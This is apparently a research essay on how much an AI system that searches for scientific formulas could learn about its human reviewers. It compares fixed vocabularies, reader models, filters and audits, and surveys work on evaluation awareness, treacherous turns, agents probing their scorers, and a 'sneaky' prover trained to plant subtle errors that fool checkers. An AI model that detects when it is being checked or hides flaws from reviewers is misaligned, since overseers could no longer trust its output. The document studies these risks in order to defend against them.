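### What a system could learn from each selector

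A rule that favours short formulas is poor evidence of human readers, since short formulas also save memory and computing time. Penalties for particular operations can be better evidence. A computer takes about as long to work out sin(cos x) as to work out a sine and a cosine separately, yet Virgolin and colleagues' 2020 score subtracts an extra 4.5 points when one is nested inside the other. Computing time doesn't explain that penalty, but the difficulty of reading nested operations does. If the laboratory copied the penalty into a fixed vocabulary, the vocabulary would contain the same evidence of human readers.

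A system can also infer something about its readers' minds from the choice of words, to the extent that people choose the primitives they think with. The laboratory can remove some of this information by replacing names such as "variance" with code numbers. The code numbers would still show which operations are easy to express, but not what people call them. Either way, the list doesn't record any mistakes physicists have made.

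A general reader model, fitted to answers from many people, gives a system more information about its overseers. The 2020 score shows directly what an average reader finds hard. It is less informative about errors that readers miss, because it multiplies the share of correct answers by average confidence. A formula scores 50% if half its readers misunderstand it and all of them are fully confident, but also if everyone understands it and is only half confident. Only the first formula is a good place to hide a flaw. A reward model trained on approval is more informative about missed errors, because it can learn what made people accept wrong answers.

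A model of the actual reviewers could contain their individual habits, such as one physicist's tendency to skim the law of cooling. It could also reveal when they are at work. The network in ML-PIE, Virgolin and colleagues' personalized system, changes only after the user clicks, so a search that recorded its scores could infer from a change in the same formula's score that someone had just responded.

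| What a system could learn | Fixed vocabulary | General reader model | Model of the actual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the outputs | A weak hint | Yes | Yes |
| What kind of mind reads them | Hints in the words and costs | An average reader | These particular readers |
| Which errors that mind misses | Nothing directly | Common errors, if the data reveal them | These readers' own errors |
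| When an output is checked, and by whom | Nothing | Nothing | Who checks, and perhaps when |

A system could learn these things if it could inspect the selector or train against it. They concern people, but a system may also investigate a program that scores it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how a program scored their test.

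The laboratory can remove this reason to investigate by giving the system the whole table of points, since the table contains nothing about a physicist that would help a flawed formula pass review. A model of the reviewers does contain such information, so the laboratory would have to keep it hidden. It would also have to hide any held-back measurements, which are useful as a test only while the system doesn't have them.

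### Christiano's case against hiding people

In his 2021 post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Paul Christiano asked whether hiding information about people could make an AI more honest, and mostly concluded that it couldn't. The post concerns an AI that learns to answer questions. Its developers want it to report what it knows, but it might instead learn to predict what a person would say.

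Suppose a thermometer sticks at 20 degrees while the block is still at 60. An honest system that has worked this out answers "60". A system that predicts the physicist's answer gives "20", and it scores better if the physicist does the marking. The hope is that, for a system with no information about people, honest answers would be easier to learn than predictions of people's answers.

Christiano accepted that withholding all information about people would work against one version of the problem, in which a system reuses a human model it already has. But he thought some information would inevitably leak, because the things people make are evidence of how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A system might be able to use this evidence to predict people's answers but not to answer honestly, and training could then produce something between the two. He thought a moderate leak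 might be fine, though it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

The laboratory's vocabulary gives the system information about its overseers, but removing it would leave other sources. The system would still receive temperatures in degrees Celsius, taken exactly a minute apart by someone who stopped after half an hour. The argument for a fixed vocabulary therefore can't be that it is the only human artefact the system sees.

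Hiding information doesn't help at all against Christiano's other version of the problem, in which a system could learn to translate between its own model of the world and people's different one, then answer according to the people's model. Christiano argued that the system could already work out what people believe from the answers it is trained on. For example, if physicists label thousands of cases and a few involve a stuck thermometer, the system could infer from their labels that they trust the thermometer.

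Revealing information about overseers is a bigger problem for a learned reader model than for a fixed vocabulary. A reader model is built from people's answers, while the fixed vocabulary's table of points contains no verdict on any formula. A system trained only on the points and the fit to the readings never learns what a physicist thought of its work. The laboratory loses this advantage if it also trains the system on the physicist's approval.

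Christiano's more general worry was "security through obscurity", a computer security term for protection that fails once an attacker learns how it works. He disliked making safety depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, and he thought the worry was especially serious here. He had sometimes hoped that developers could add other AI systems to the training process to make it too complex for a system to reason about. He compared that to keeping a key secret rather than hiding the details of the protocol. If a system learns how people think, developers can't change that the way they could replace a leaked key.

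He preferred methods that work even if an AI has a good model of people and of its own training. But he granted that hiding information defeated the specific arguments he had recently made for why honest answers are hard to train, and he said he might return to it if other approaches failed. His objections are strongest against a laboratory that relies only on the AI's ignorance. They are weaker if that ignorance is an extra precaution, though it would then be hard to tell how much protection it adds.

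### The trouble with measuring ignorance

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested looking at designs in which an AI forgets a certain fact no matter how often someone tells it. Christiano described these designs as a game in which an adversary tries to extract the fact from the AI's internal states, and training changes the AI until the adversary fails. The adversary must not already know the fact, or its success would prove nothing about the AI.

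This can work for a coin toss. Before each of 1,000 training runs, developers toss a coin and show the system the result. The adversary then tries to predict the result from the system's internal states alone. If it is right about half the time, it has found no trace of the result in those states.

For facts about what people are like, the same test would require training the system many times in worlds where people are different. Christiano considered training the adversary to answer questions about people instead, but then the adversary might learn the facts itself. If developers prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, a system that does know about people might be able to hide its knowledge from the adversary.

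The laboratory could still run a limited version. It could fit one reader model to physicists and another to electrical engineers, toss a coin to choose one for each training run, and see whether an adversary can tell from the system's internal states which one was used. This would detect knowledge of how the groups differ, but not of anything they have in common, such as a habit of skimming familiar formulas.

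*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in the measurement of dangerous knowledge. Suppose developers draw a safe dataset and a harmful one independently, then train a model only on the safe one. The model has zero mutual information with the harmful dataset, but the safe data can still support the harmful task. Similarly, the laboratory could withhold every verdict its physicists have given, and the system might still learn enough from other sources to predict some of them.

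Garrabrant also thought mutual information was the wrong measure of whether a system models people. He suspected the right one would be something like "logical mutual information", which he said nobody had invented yet.

Withholding knowledge seems to work in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI, describes experiments that filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of training text. Filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, removed an unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. It also worked better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions proposals to filter out text about AI evaluation and monitoring, which is closer to what the laboratory needs. It also notes that a developer could train filtered knowledge back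 in fairly efficiently, so a filter may keep a system ignorant only until it learns the missing material some other way.

### Which thoughts an inspector can recognise

In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant argued that an inspector could enforce a ban on all modelling of people more easily than a ban on manipulation alone. The inspector could watch for the moment when a system starts thinking about people, so the ban doesn't require the system to stay ignorant forever. He guessed that learning to recognise such thoughts in a very capable system might take twenty years of serious work.

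An alarm that goes off when a system starts to work out what its readers are like gives the inspector a chance to stop it before it uses the knowledge. This partly answers the worry about security through obscurity. The alarm stays usable with a fixed vocabulary, because the penalty for using "variance" is a fact about symbols that the system can apply without thinking about a reader. A learned reader model would keep setting the alarm off.

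But the alarm would be hard to build. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs inside a model that it is talking to an evaluator, a narrower target than thoughts about people. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two. They then used this average to sort new prompts into tests and ordinary conversations.

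Heidari and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In each of six models, the best layer scored above 0.7, but several layers did worse than guessing, especially in the Olmo models. The researchers could produce examples of both conditions by changing the prompt, but an inspector of a restricted system couldn't get examples of thoughts about people from a system that really has none.

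Garrabrant also admitted that his approach has its own safety risk. A system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to discover how by some process like evolution, and the result could be alien and hard to understand. He thought it only moderately likely that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and he wanted researchers to study both kinds of risk.

Shah replied that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on a system's task, and much less on the source of its feedback. People could train a physics system without teaching it much about themselves, though he conceded that feedback on its reasoning would teach it more about them than feedback on its results. A system for sales or marketing would have to model people no matter who trained it.

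Shah's point is about the source of feedback in general, but it also helps distinguish the two selectors. Finding a short formula that fits the temperatures involves only a metal block and a list of symbols, but finding the formula a physicist is most likely to accept is partly about the physicist. By Shah's reasoning, a learned reader model gives a system a reason to model people that a table of points doesn't, even if the same physicists produced both.

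His other reply applies to both selectors. He thought a science system without human models would be less risky than the alternatives if it were somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening if it were vastly smarter. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn quickly and then carry out what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it can defeat its overseers. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

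This reply is convincing for a system that can act in the world and collect its own information, but less so for a program that searches for a formula and then stops, since such a program has no obvious use for resources and no way to investigate anyone. Between these extremes, a vocabulary's safety advantage probably shrinks as the system gets better at drawing conclusions from small hints.

### Evaluation awareness in language models

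Researchers have fairly thoroughly measured evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use, in ordinary language models. It is the part of situational awareness closest to knowing when someone is checking.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked twelve models whether each record came from a test, using up to five questions selected separately for each model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. Asking a model directly shows whether it can recognise a test, if it answers honestly, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

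Some models suggest, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The version with more training made such remarks roughly twice as often. This kind of reinforcement learning typically rewards answers that a program can check, so a programmed scorer may also encourage a model to think about tests.

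A model's remarks don't reliably show whether it has detected a test, however. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness, although the models' internal activity differed between tests and ordinary conversations. The strength of this internal signal on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test.

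Models may also recognise tests for superficial reasons. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 openly available models and found that 24 recognised tests better than chance. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. When the researchers used prompts in which a benchmark's format no longer revealed its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 had mostly been recognising what test questions look like, and its score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

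The effect of model size is less clear. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a consistent relationship with size in four families of models. That study looked at signals inside the models, whereas Nayan and colleagues scored the models' answers, so both results can be right.

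How a model interprets a test also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared cases in which one model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions with cases in which it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. Recognising a test is therefore different from identifying what the tester is looking for. Some models seem to do both. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their precise purpose.

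### Why restricted systems may differ

These results are weak evidence about a domain-restricted system, because every model in these studies learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of AI models and how developers test them. *Taken out of context* (2023) found that models could pass a test after training on a written description of it, with no examples. A domain-restricted system could therefore learn more about its overseers from one page of the laboratory's review manual, included in the physics data by mistake, than from the whole list of primitives.

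Heidari and colleagues found that a model could internally distinguish tests from conversations before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Training on general text was enough to produce this signal, and further training strengthened it. A restricted system would have neither the general text nor the assistant training. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

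These studies didn't include a restricted system, so they don't show that one would fail to notice a test. Such a system might notice a test without having any concept of one. Suppose the laboratory trains its system on artificial cooling data, in which every block starts at a round number of degrees and the room never warms up, while real readings are messier. The system could learn to treat the two kinds of data differently without knowing that physicists exist, much as Gemma 2 mostly recognised a format.

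The system could then guess roughly when someone is checking, though neither a fixed vocabulary nor a reader model would have given it that ability. The laboratory can make the guess useless by waiting until the system has returned its formulas, then choosing real problems at random to audit.

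## Keeping the reader model in the evaluator and out of the generator

If the laboratory decides that a list of twenty primitives doesn't serve its physicists well enough and wants a learned reader model, it can still try to keep the model's information about physicists away from the program that finds the formulas. How well this works depends on which of four possible places the reader model is put in.

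A reader model is inside the generator if the search uses its scores while building a formula. Virgolin and colleagues' searches worked this way, since the 2020 score helped determine which formulas supplied parts for new ones. The model is a training signal if it scores finished formulas and the laboratory then adjusts the generator to produce more like the high scorers. It is a filter if the laboratory uses it to pick one formula from a finished batch and feeds nothing about the choice back to the generator. It is an audit if the laboratory uses it to evaluate a formula already selected, and people use the result only to decide how far to trust that formula.

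| Placement | What reaches the generator | Does it affect which formula the physicist sees? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the generator | A prediction about readers for any formula the search tries | Yes |
| Training signal | Scores, which training turns into lasting changes in the generator | Yes |
| Filter | Nothing | Yes |
| Audit | Nothing | No |

A filter keeps information about readers out of the generator, but it doesn't make the physicist's own review independent, because it uses information about readers' mistakes to choose what the physicist reads. An audit avoids this problem because it has no influence on the formula being reviewed. It could still include a warning, for example, that physicists often misread formulas of this kind.

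### Choosing the best of sixteen

Suppose the generator produces 16 formulas that fit the temperature readings, and the reader model picks the one with the highest predicted readability. The choice has 16 possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

To see how far the filter shifts the results, rank every formula that the generator might produce by predicted readability, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random formula is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of 16 falls below rank u only if all 16 do, which has a probability of u^16. Selection therefore makes formulas near rank u

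16u^15

times as common as before. Formulas in the middle of the scale become 2,048 times rarer, and those at the very top become 16 times as common. The usual measure of the overall shift is the average natural logarithm of this factor over the formulas that the filter returns. The average of ln u for the best of 16 is −1/16, so the shift is

ln 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and 1.84 nats is about 2.65 bits. The shift is smaller if the reader model scores some formulas equally.

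For safety, the maximum factor of 16 is more useful than the average. If the generator produces a particular misleading formula once in a million attempts, the filter returns it at most 16 times in a million. This protection weakens as the batch grows. A batch of 100,000 would contain the same formula almost 10% of the time, and a reader model that predicts approval might well choose it. The protection is also weak against common flaws. If one formula in ten has a flaw that physicists overlook, about 81% of batches of 16 contain at least one such formula.

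If the laboratory asks for another formula whenever the audit rejects one, it can turn the audit into a filter without meaning to. In the earlier example, the physicist passed 125 formulas out of 1,000. If the laboratory repeats the request until a formula passes, each acceptable-looking formula becomes eight times as common, a shift of 3 bits, and nobody is left to check the result independently.

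Training the generator on the filter's choices could give it much more information from the reader model. Ten thousand choices at up to 4 bits each could pass on up to 40,000 bits, about five times as much as all the answers to the 2020 survey could contain. However, the choices can't reveal more about readers than the reader model itself contains. The 2020 score contains only its features and the roughly 40 bits in its penalties, but a reward model built from a language model could contain much more.

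Repeated training also removes the factor-of-16 protection. If the generator learned to imitate the filter's choices perfectly, picking the best of 16 from the new generator would be the same as picking the best of 256 from the old one. After four such rounds of training, it would be the same as picking the best of 16^5, or about a million. If the reader model scores the one-in-a-million formula highest, the laboratory would then receive it about 65% of the time. Real training imitates less perfectly, so the probability would rise more slowly.

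### Feedback on results and feedback on process

The generator can learn about people from the feedback used to train it, even if the laboratory has no reader model. Shah conceded to Garrabrant that feedback on the process behind a result carries more information about people than feedback on the result itself. Results can be nearly independent of people, but Shah saw no neat, correct way to judge how someone reasons without relying on human judgement.

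For feedback on results, a program might check whether the cooling formula fits the readings. Anyone using the same readings and tolerance for thermometer error would get the same result, so even a million results would reveal nothing about the physicist except the choice of readings and tolerance. For feedback on process, the physicist might mark each of ten steps in a derivation. Some marks would follow from mathematics, but others would show that the physicist found a step too big or had learned a different method as a student.

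Shah guessed that feedback on process would give a physics system about ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made up the number. For a sales system, he put the increase at about 1%, because its results already depend on people. Garrabrant thought overseeing a system's reasoning gives it a lot of information about people even if the task itself doesn't.

A reader model's readability score is feedback on a result, the finished formula, but the standard it applies is entirely about people. Leaving out feedback on process therefore isn't enough. The laboratory must also limit its rewards to results that it can check without consulting a reader.

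Both researchers expected this to have a drawback, since a system that has to discover how to reason may reason in an alien way. Neither was enthusiastic about versions of the leading oversight methods that judged only results. If the laboratory accepts this drawback, it has to apply people's standards at some stage after the generator.

### Drexler's separate approval models

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that a broad model of human approval could apply such standards. He argued that developers could build such models before they built advanced agents, and without the risks that agents bring. They could train a model on news, fiction, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy, much of which describes what people did and what others thought of it. They could also invite crowds to invent cases that the model gets wrong, then train it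 on those cases.

Drexler stressed that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. An approval model therefore doesn't have to plan anything and can instead supply common-sense limits on plans that another system proposes. Even a rough approval model could be useful. When it can't predict whether people would approve of something, it may still predict that they would care about it, and refer the question to a person.

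He also sketched a design system with separate layers. A conversational interface translates between human language and informal concepts, a middle layer turns the concepts into technical specifications, and a core generates, simulates and scores designs. The laboratory could keep its reader model in the interface and its physics in the core.

But Drexler argued only for separating tasks. He thought broad knowledge was harmless in a system with a narrow task, and used machine translation as his example. Keeping knowledge of people out of the core would be the laboratory's addition.

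An approval model of Drexler's kind also judges something different from a reader model. It predicts what people think of a plan's consequences, such as a reactor that leaks once in ten years. A reader model predicts what they think of a description, and a good description of a bad reactor can score well. Drexler knew that approval could go wrong in this way, and suggested how to score advice so that persuasion doesn't pay. Suppose a client accepts a piece of advice with probability p and gains v by following it. A system that maximizes

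p × v

can raise its score by making the advice more persuasive. A system that maximizes v alone can't, because the value of following the advice doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow it. If design A saves ten hours a week and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while design B saves eight hours and has a 90% chance, the two rules disagree. The expected savings are 5 hours for A and 7.2 for B, so the first rule picks B and the second picks A.

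This is a good rule for the generator, but it doesn't account for whether anyone can understand design A. The laboratory would still need an interface or a selector to make the design readable. Drexler also warned that competition might favour systems whose advice is appealing, whatever rule a careful developer would choose.

### Training a model to be checkable

Drexler's proposal included no experiments. Some of the most closely related experiments use a small language model in place of a human reader, mostly as a training signal. They build on interactive proofs, a method from computer science. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes how a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover that it can't trust, which can let the verifier solve problems it couldn't solve alone.

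In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

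The researchers then added a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, froze it, and trained the prover in two roles. The prover received the most reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly and that were correct in the "helpful" role or incorrect in the "sneaky" role. For the next round, the researchers reset the verifier to its original weights and trained it on a mixture that included the prover's new solutions, so it could learn to reject tricks that had fooled the previous verifier.

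The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle. In one solution from a late round, it had to calculate how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and did the rest correctly.

For the main human test, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, then excluded four people who did no better than guessing. The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct substantially more often. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues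 call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A smaller pilot study found that people also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. The ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. If the finding holds up, training a generator against a small program, with no human verdicts, can make it better at misleading people.

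When the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. A verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this happened because a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

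They also rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, and counted the verifier as beaten once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Provers could beat verifiers a thousandth of their size until the fourth round of retraining. After the initial round, no prover beat a verifier a hundredth of its size within 8,000 training steps.

### Is a small verifier a reader model?

Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on whether solutions were correct, with no data on how readers responded to them, so by a strict definition it isn't a learned reader model. But the verifier started as a language model that had already received extra training on mathematics, including human-written proofs. It therefore contained a good deal of information about how people write and explain mathematics before it judged any solutions.

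A verifier can work without any information about readers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which a model uses a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, producing a twelve-digit answer. A simple program checks only the last pair. This program is close to a fixed vocabulary, because people wrote it and it contains no information about readers. But it would accept an answer in which the other ten digits were wrong, so a verifier can be easy to fool even if it contains nothing about people.

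In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide some evidence on what small readers have in common. They collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They gave two weaker models longer and longer opening portions of each chain and recorded how often they reached the correct answer. A chain that helps a weak reader throughout gets a high score.

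The two weak readers ranked the 12 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, and a slightly stronger reader agreed closely with both. If different weak readers struggle with the same reasoning, a small verifier may be useful mainly because it is weak, rather than because it resembles a particular person. But all these readers had learned from human writing, which could also explain the agreement. Testing a verifier trained only on machine-generated proofs would help separate the two explanations.

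The study is also relevant to the laboratory's preference for short formulas. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest chains, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh for usefulness to weak readers. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked eleventh. But Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-best accuracy and ranked first, and the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest.

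A small verifier built from a language model is therefore best seen as a weak, general reader model. It captures roughly how people write mathematics, but not which mistakes the laboratory's physicists make. A verifier with hand-written rules is closer to a vocabulary. The laboratory can't rely on either kind indefinitely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a capable enough system will eventually break any fixed verifier it trains against. Making a learned verifier larger helps, but not reliably. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that attacks still fooled a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model 12% of the time on average.

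### A translator that doesn't know physics

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem in whatever way works best, while another rewrites the solution so that people can read it. They hoped this would avoid the legibility tax, since nobody would be training the solver to write well. They also worried that pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

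Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver for correct answers and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time on its own and 56.9% with the translator. Their version of the original single-model method scored 22.3%. They acknowledge that the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

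Kim and Lee measure faithfulness by whether the translator's answer matches the solver's, a narrow test that it passed 99.8% of the time. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator gives 42 and 126 and then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. A sneaky translator shows the same two steps but answers 126. The faithful translation is correct and shorter than the solver's solution, but it omits the calculation behind the final answer, which is the only place the two translations differ. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

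Their translator started from the same language model as the solver, so it could do some mathematics itself. The laboratory could go further and use a translator that knows about physicists but knows no physics. Such a translator couldn't deliberately hide a flaw, because it couldn't tell a flawed formula from a sound one. It might still do harm by accident, such as by calling a mean square a "variance" because its readers know that word better, dropping a small term to make a formula tidier, or putting the words "tested from 0 to 30 minutes" where readers don't look.

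The share of accepted formulas that are sound depends heavily on what the laboratory trains the translator to do. In the earlier audit, the physicist accepted 80% of the 100 sound formulas and 5% of the 900 flawed ones, so 64% of the accepted formulas were sound. Suppose a translator trained on approval makes every formula more convincing, and the two acceptance rates rise to 95% and 20%. The physicist then accepts 95 sound formulas and 180 flawed ones, and the sound share falls to 35%. Suppose instead that a translator trained on comprehension, using questions with right answers, raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 3%. The physicist then accepts 90 sound formulas and 27 flawed ones, and 77% of the accepted formulas are sound.

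The laboratory can also check the translation. If the core returns T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t) and the translator rewrites it as T = 20 + (80 − 20)e^(−t/10), an algebra program can confirm that the two are equal. It would reject a version with a missing term or a different measure of spread. This check doesn't cover explanations in words, and the translator can still choose among equivalent formulas. Showing the core's original formula beside the translation would at least let a careful physicist compare them.

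### How verdicts get back to the generator

Keeping the reader model out of the generator prevents the generator from tailoring its output to its readers' mistakes. A frozen generator that has never received a verdict makes the same errors whoever the reader is, and it can't use verdicts to detect when someone is checking. The filter or translator can still favour errors that physicists miss, but only among those the generator makes.

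The reader model stays out of the generator only if the generator has no human model of its own and no verdict about readers ever changes what it produces. Kirchner and colleagues' prover fails both conditions because it came from the same family of language models as its verifier and trained on the verifier's scores. A domain-restricted generator could meet the first condition and still fail the second in ways that are easy to overlook.

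Drexler's design system has one such weakness because it stores new designs in a shared library for later work to build on, and experience with designs in use informs future ones. If a design has to please its readers to get into the library, the library gradually becomes a record of what pleases them, and a core that builds on it learns from their verdicts. The laboratory could avoid this by storing every design that passes the physical tests, including those the reader model rejected.

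People can also carry verdicts back to the generator. A physicist who asks for "something shorter, without sines" tells it a little about what physicists like. If the laboratory trains eight versions of the generator and keeps the one whose formulas do best in the audit, that choice passes on up to 3 bits through the outer loop, even though no program has trained on a verdict. Ten such choices could pass on 30 bits, far below the 138 bits it can take to specify twenty primitives. Training on the choices of a best-of-16 filter could pass on more than 138 bits after only 35 formulas.

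## What happens when a fixed vocabulary has to grow

A laboratory that never changes its vocabulary removes one way for verdicts to reach the generator. But its twenty primitives suit the results that physicists knew when they wrote the list. New results often depend on quantities that nobody has named yet, and a selector that favours short formulas tends to pass over those results.

### A word that pays for itself

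Suppose the laboratory moves on to larger blocks, whose centres stay hot long after their surfaces have cooled. It tests six shapes, including spheres and long cylinders, in several sizes, all in copper. In simplified form, the same law covers every shape. The share of the starting temperature difference that remains at the centre after t seconds is e^(aF), where a is a negative number that depends on the shape and

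F = kt / (ρcL²).

Here k is how well the material conducts heat, ρ is its density, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, and L is the size of the block. Engineers call F the Fourier number. It measures the time that has passed relative to the time heat takes to spread through the block.

With each operation written before the things it acts on, F is

÷ × k t × × ρ c square L,

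which is 10 symbols. Each law adds an exponential, a multiplication sign and a, so it takes 13 symbols, and the six laws take 78. If the laboratory makes F a word, the definition takes 10 symbols and each law takes 4, for a total of 34. The new word saves 44 symbols. In general, naming a pattern of m symbols that occurs n times saves

nm − (m + n)

symbols. A pattern that occurs only once costs a symbol to name, so a selector that scores one formula at a time never has a reason to define F.

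Without the word F, the selector would reject the general law in favour of e^(at/L²), where a has a different value than in the law. Every copper block has the same conductivity, density and heat capacity, so this formula fits the readings just as well and takes 7 symbols instead of 13, but its constant is wrong for aluminium. Once F is in the vocabulary, the general law takes only 4 symbols, so the selector chooses it.

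Enlarging the alphabet can also lengthen the codes for existing symbols. If the vocabulary had 16 symbols at 4 bits each, adding a seventeenth would lengthen every code to 5 bits. The six laws would still shrink from 312 bits to 170, ignoring the digits of a. But every symbol in the laboratory's other formulas would take an extra bit, and if those formulas contained more than 142 symbols, the whole collection would get longer. Taking the new word's code from a rarely used symbol, such as the sine, avoids most of this increase.

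Nobody could have written modern mathematics without adding such definitions to its vocabulary. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated how long the entries in Mathlib, Lean's main library, would be without any definitions. The longest would take about 10^104 primitive symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra layer of definitions roughly doubles the expanded length of an entry, while the length that people write stays about the same.

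### Who chooses the new words

People can write the new definitions themselves, the system can add whatever shortens its own results, or a learned reader model can pick the candidate words that people are most likely to understand. Only the first option keeps the vocabulary fixed, in the sense that the system can't change it.

These methods can produce different words from the same results. A program that compressed the copper laws would define t/L², which takes 4 symbols, rather than F. The definition and six laws would then take 28 symbols instead of 34. A physicist who planned to test aluminium next month might still define F, because the six laws would also cover aluminium. With t/L², the laboratory would need six more laws with new constants, bringing the total to 52 symbols. A reader model might pick whichever quantity the physicists had learned as students.

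People seem to choose words with future work in mind. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to build patterns on a grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations. Participants could save any pattern they made along the way and reuse it. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one. The other half saw groups of four patterns that shared a hidden component, so compressing past solutions was a poor guide to what would be useful next.

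In the second group, the patterns that people saved most often shortened the whole series more than those chosen by a language model or by a program that compressed only past solutions. The comparison pooled the most popular choices, so it is weaker evidence about any one person, and the researchers didn't model how people anticipate future tasks. Still, a physicist's definition may reflect a judgement about which experiments are coming, which a program can't recover from old results alone.

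### How a program builds its own library

Library learning is the name for methods that solve many small tasks and turn the parts their solutions share into new words. An influential early system is DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built to write short programs from examples. Given a few unsorted lists and their sorted versions, for instance, it has to write a program that sorts lists. It repeats three phases:

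1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve its tasks. A neural network suggests which ones to try first.
2. In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent ways and looks for shared parts. It adds a part to the library if this reduces the length of the library plus the length of all the rewritten solutions, and stops when no addition helps.
3. In the "dreaming" phase, it makes up new tasks by running random programs written in the enlarged library. It trains the neural network on these tasks and on the ones it has already solved.

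The rewriting matters because two solutions can share an idea without sharing any text. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number. After rewriting, both contain the instruction "do this to every item", which DreamCoder can then add as a word. This example had about 10^14 possible rewritings, so the researchers had to design a compact way to store and search them.

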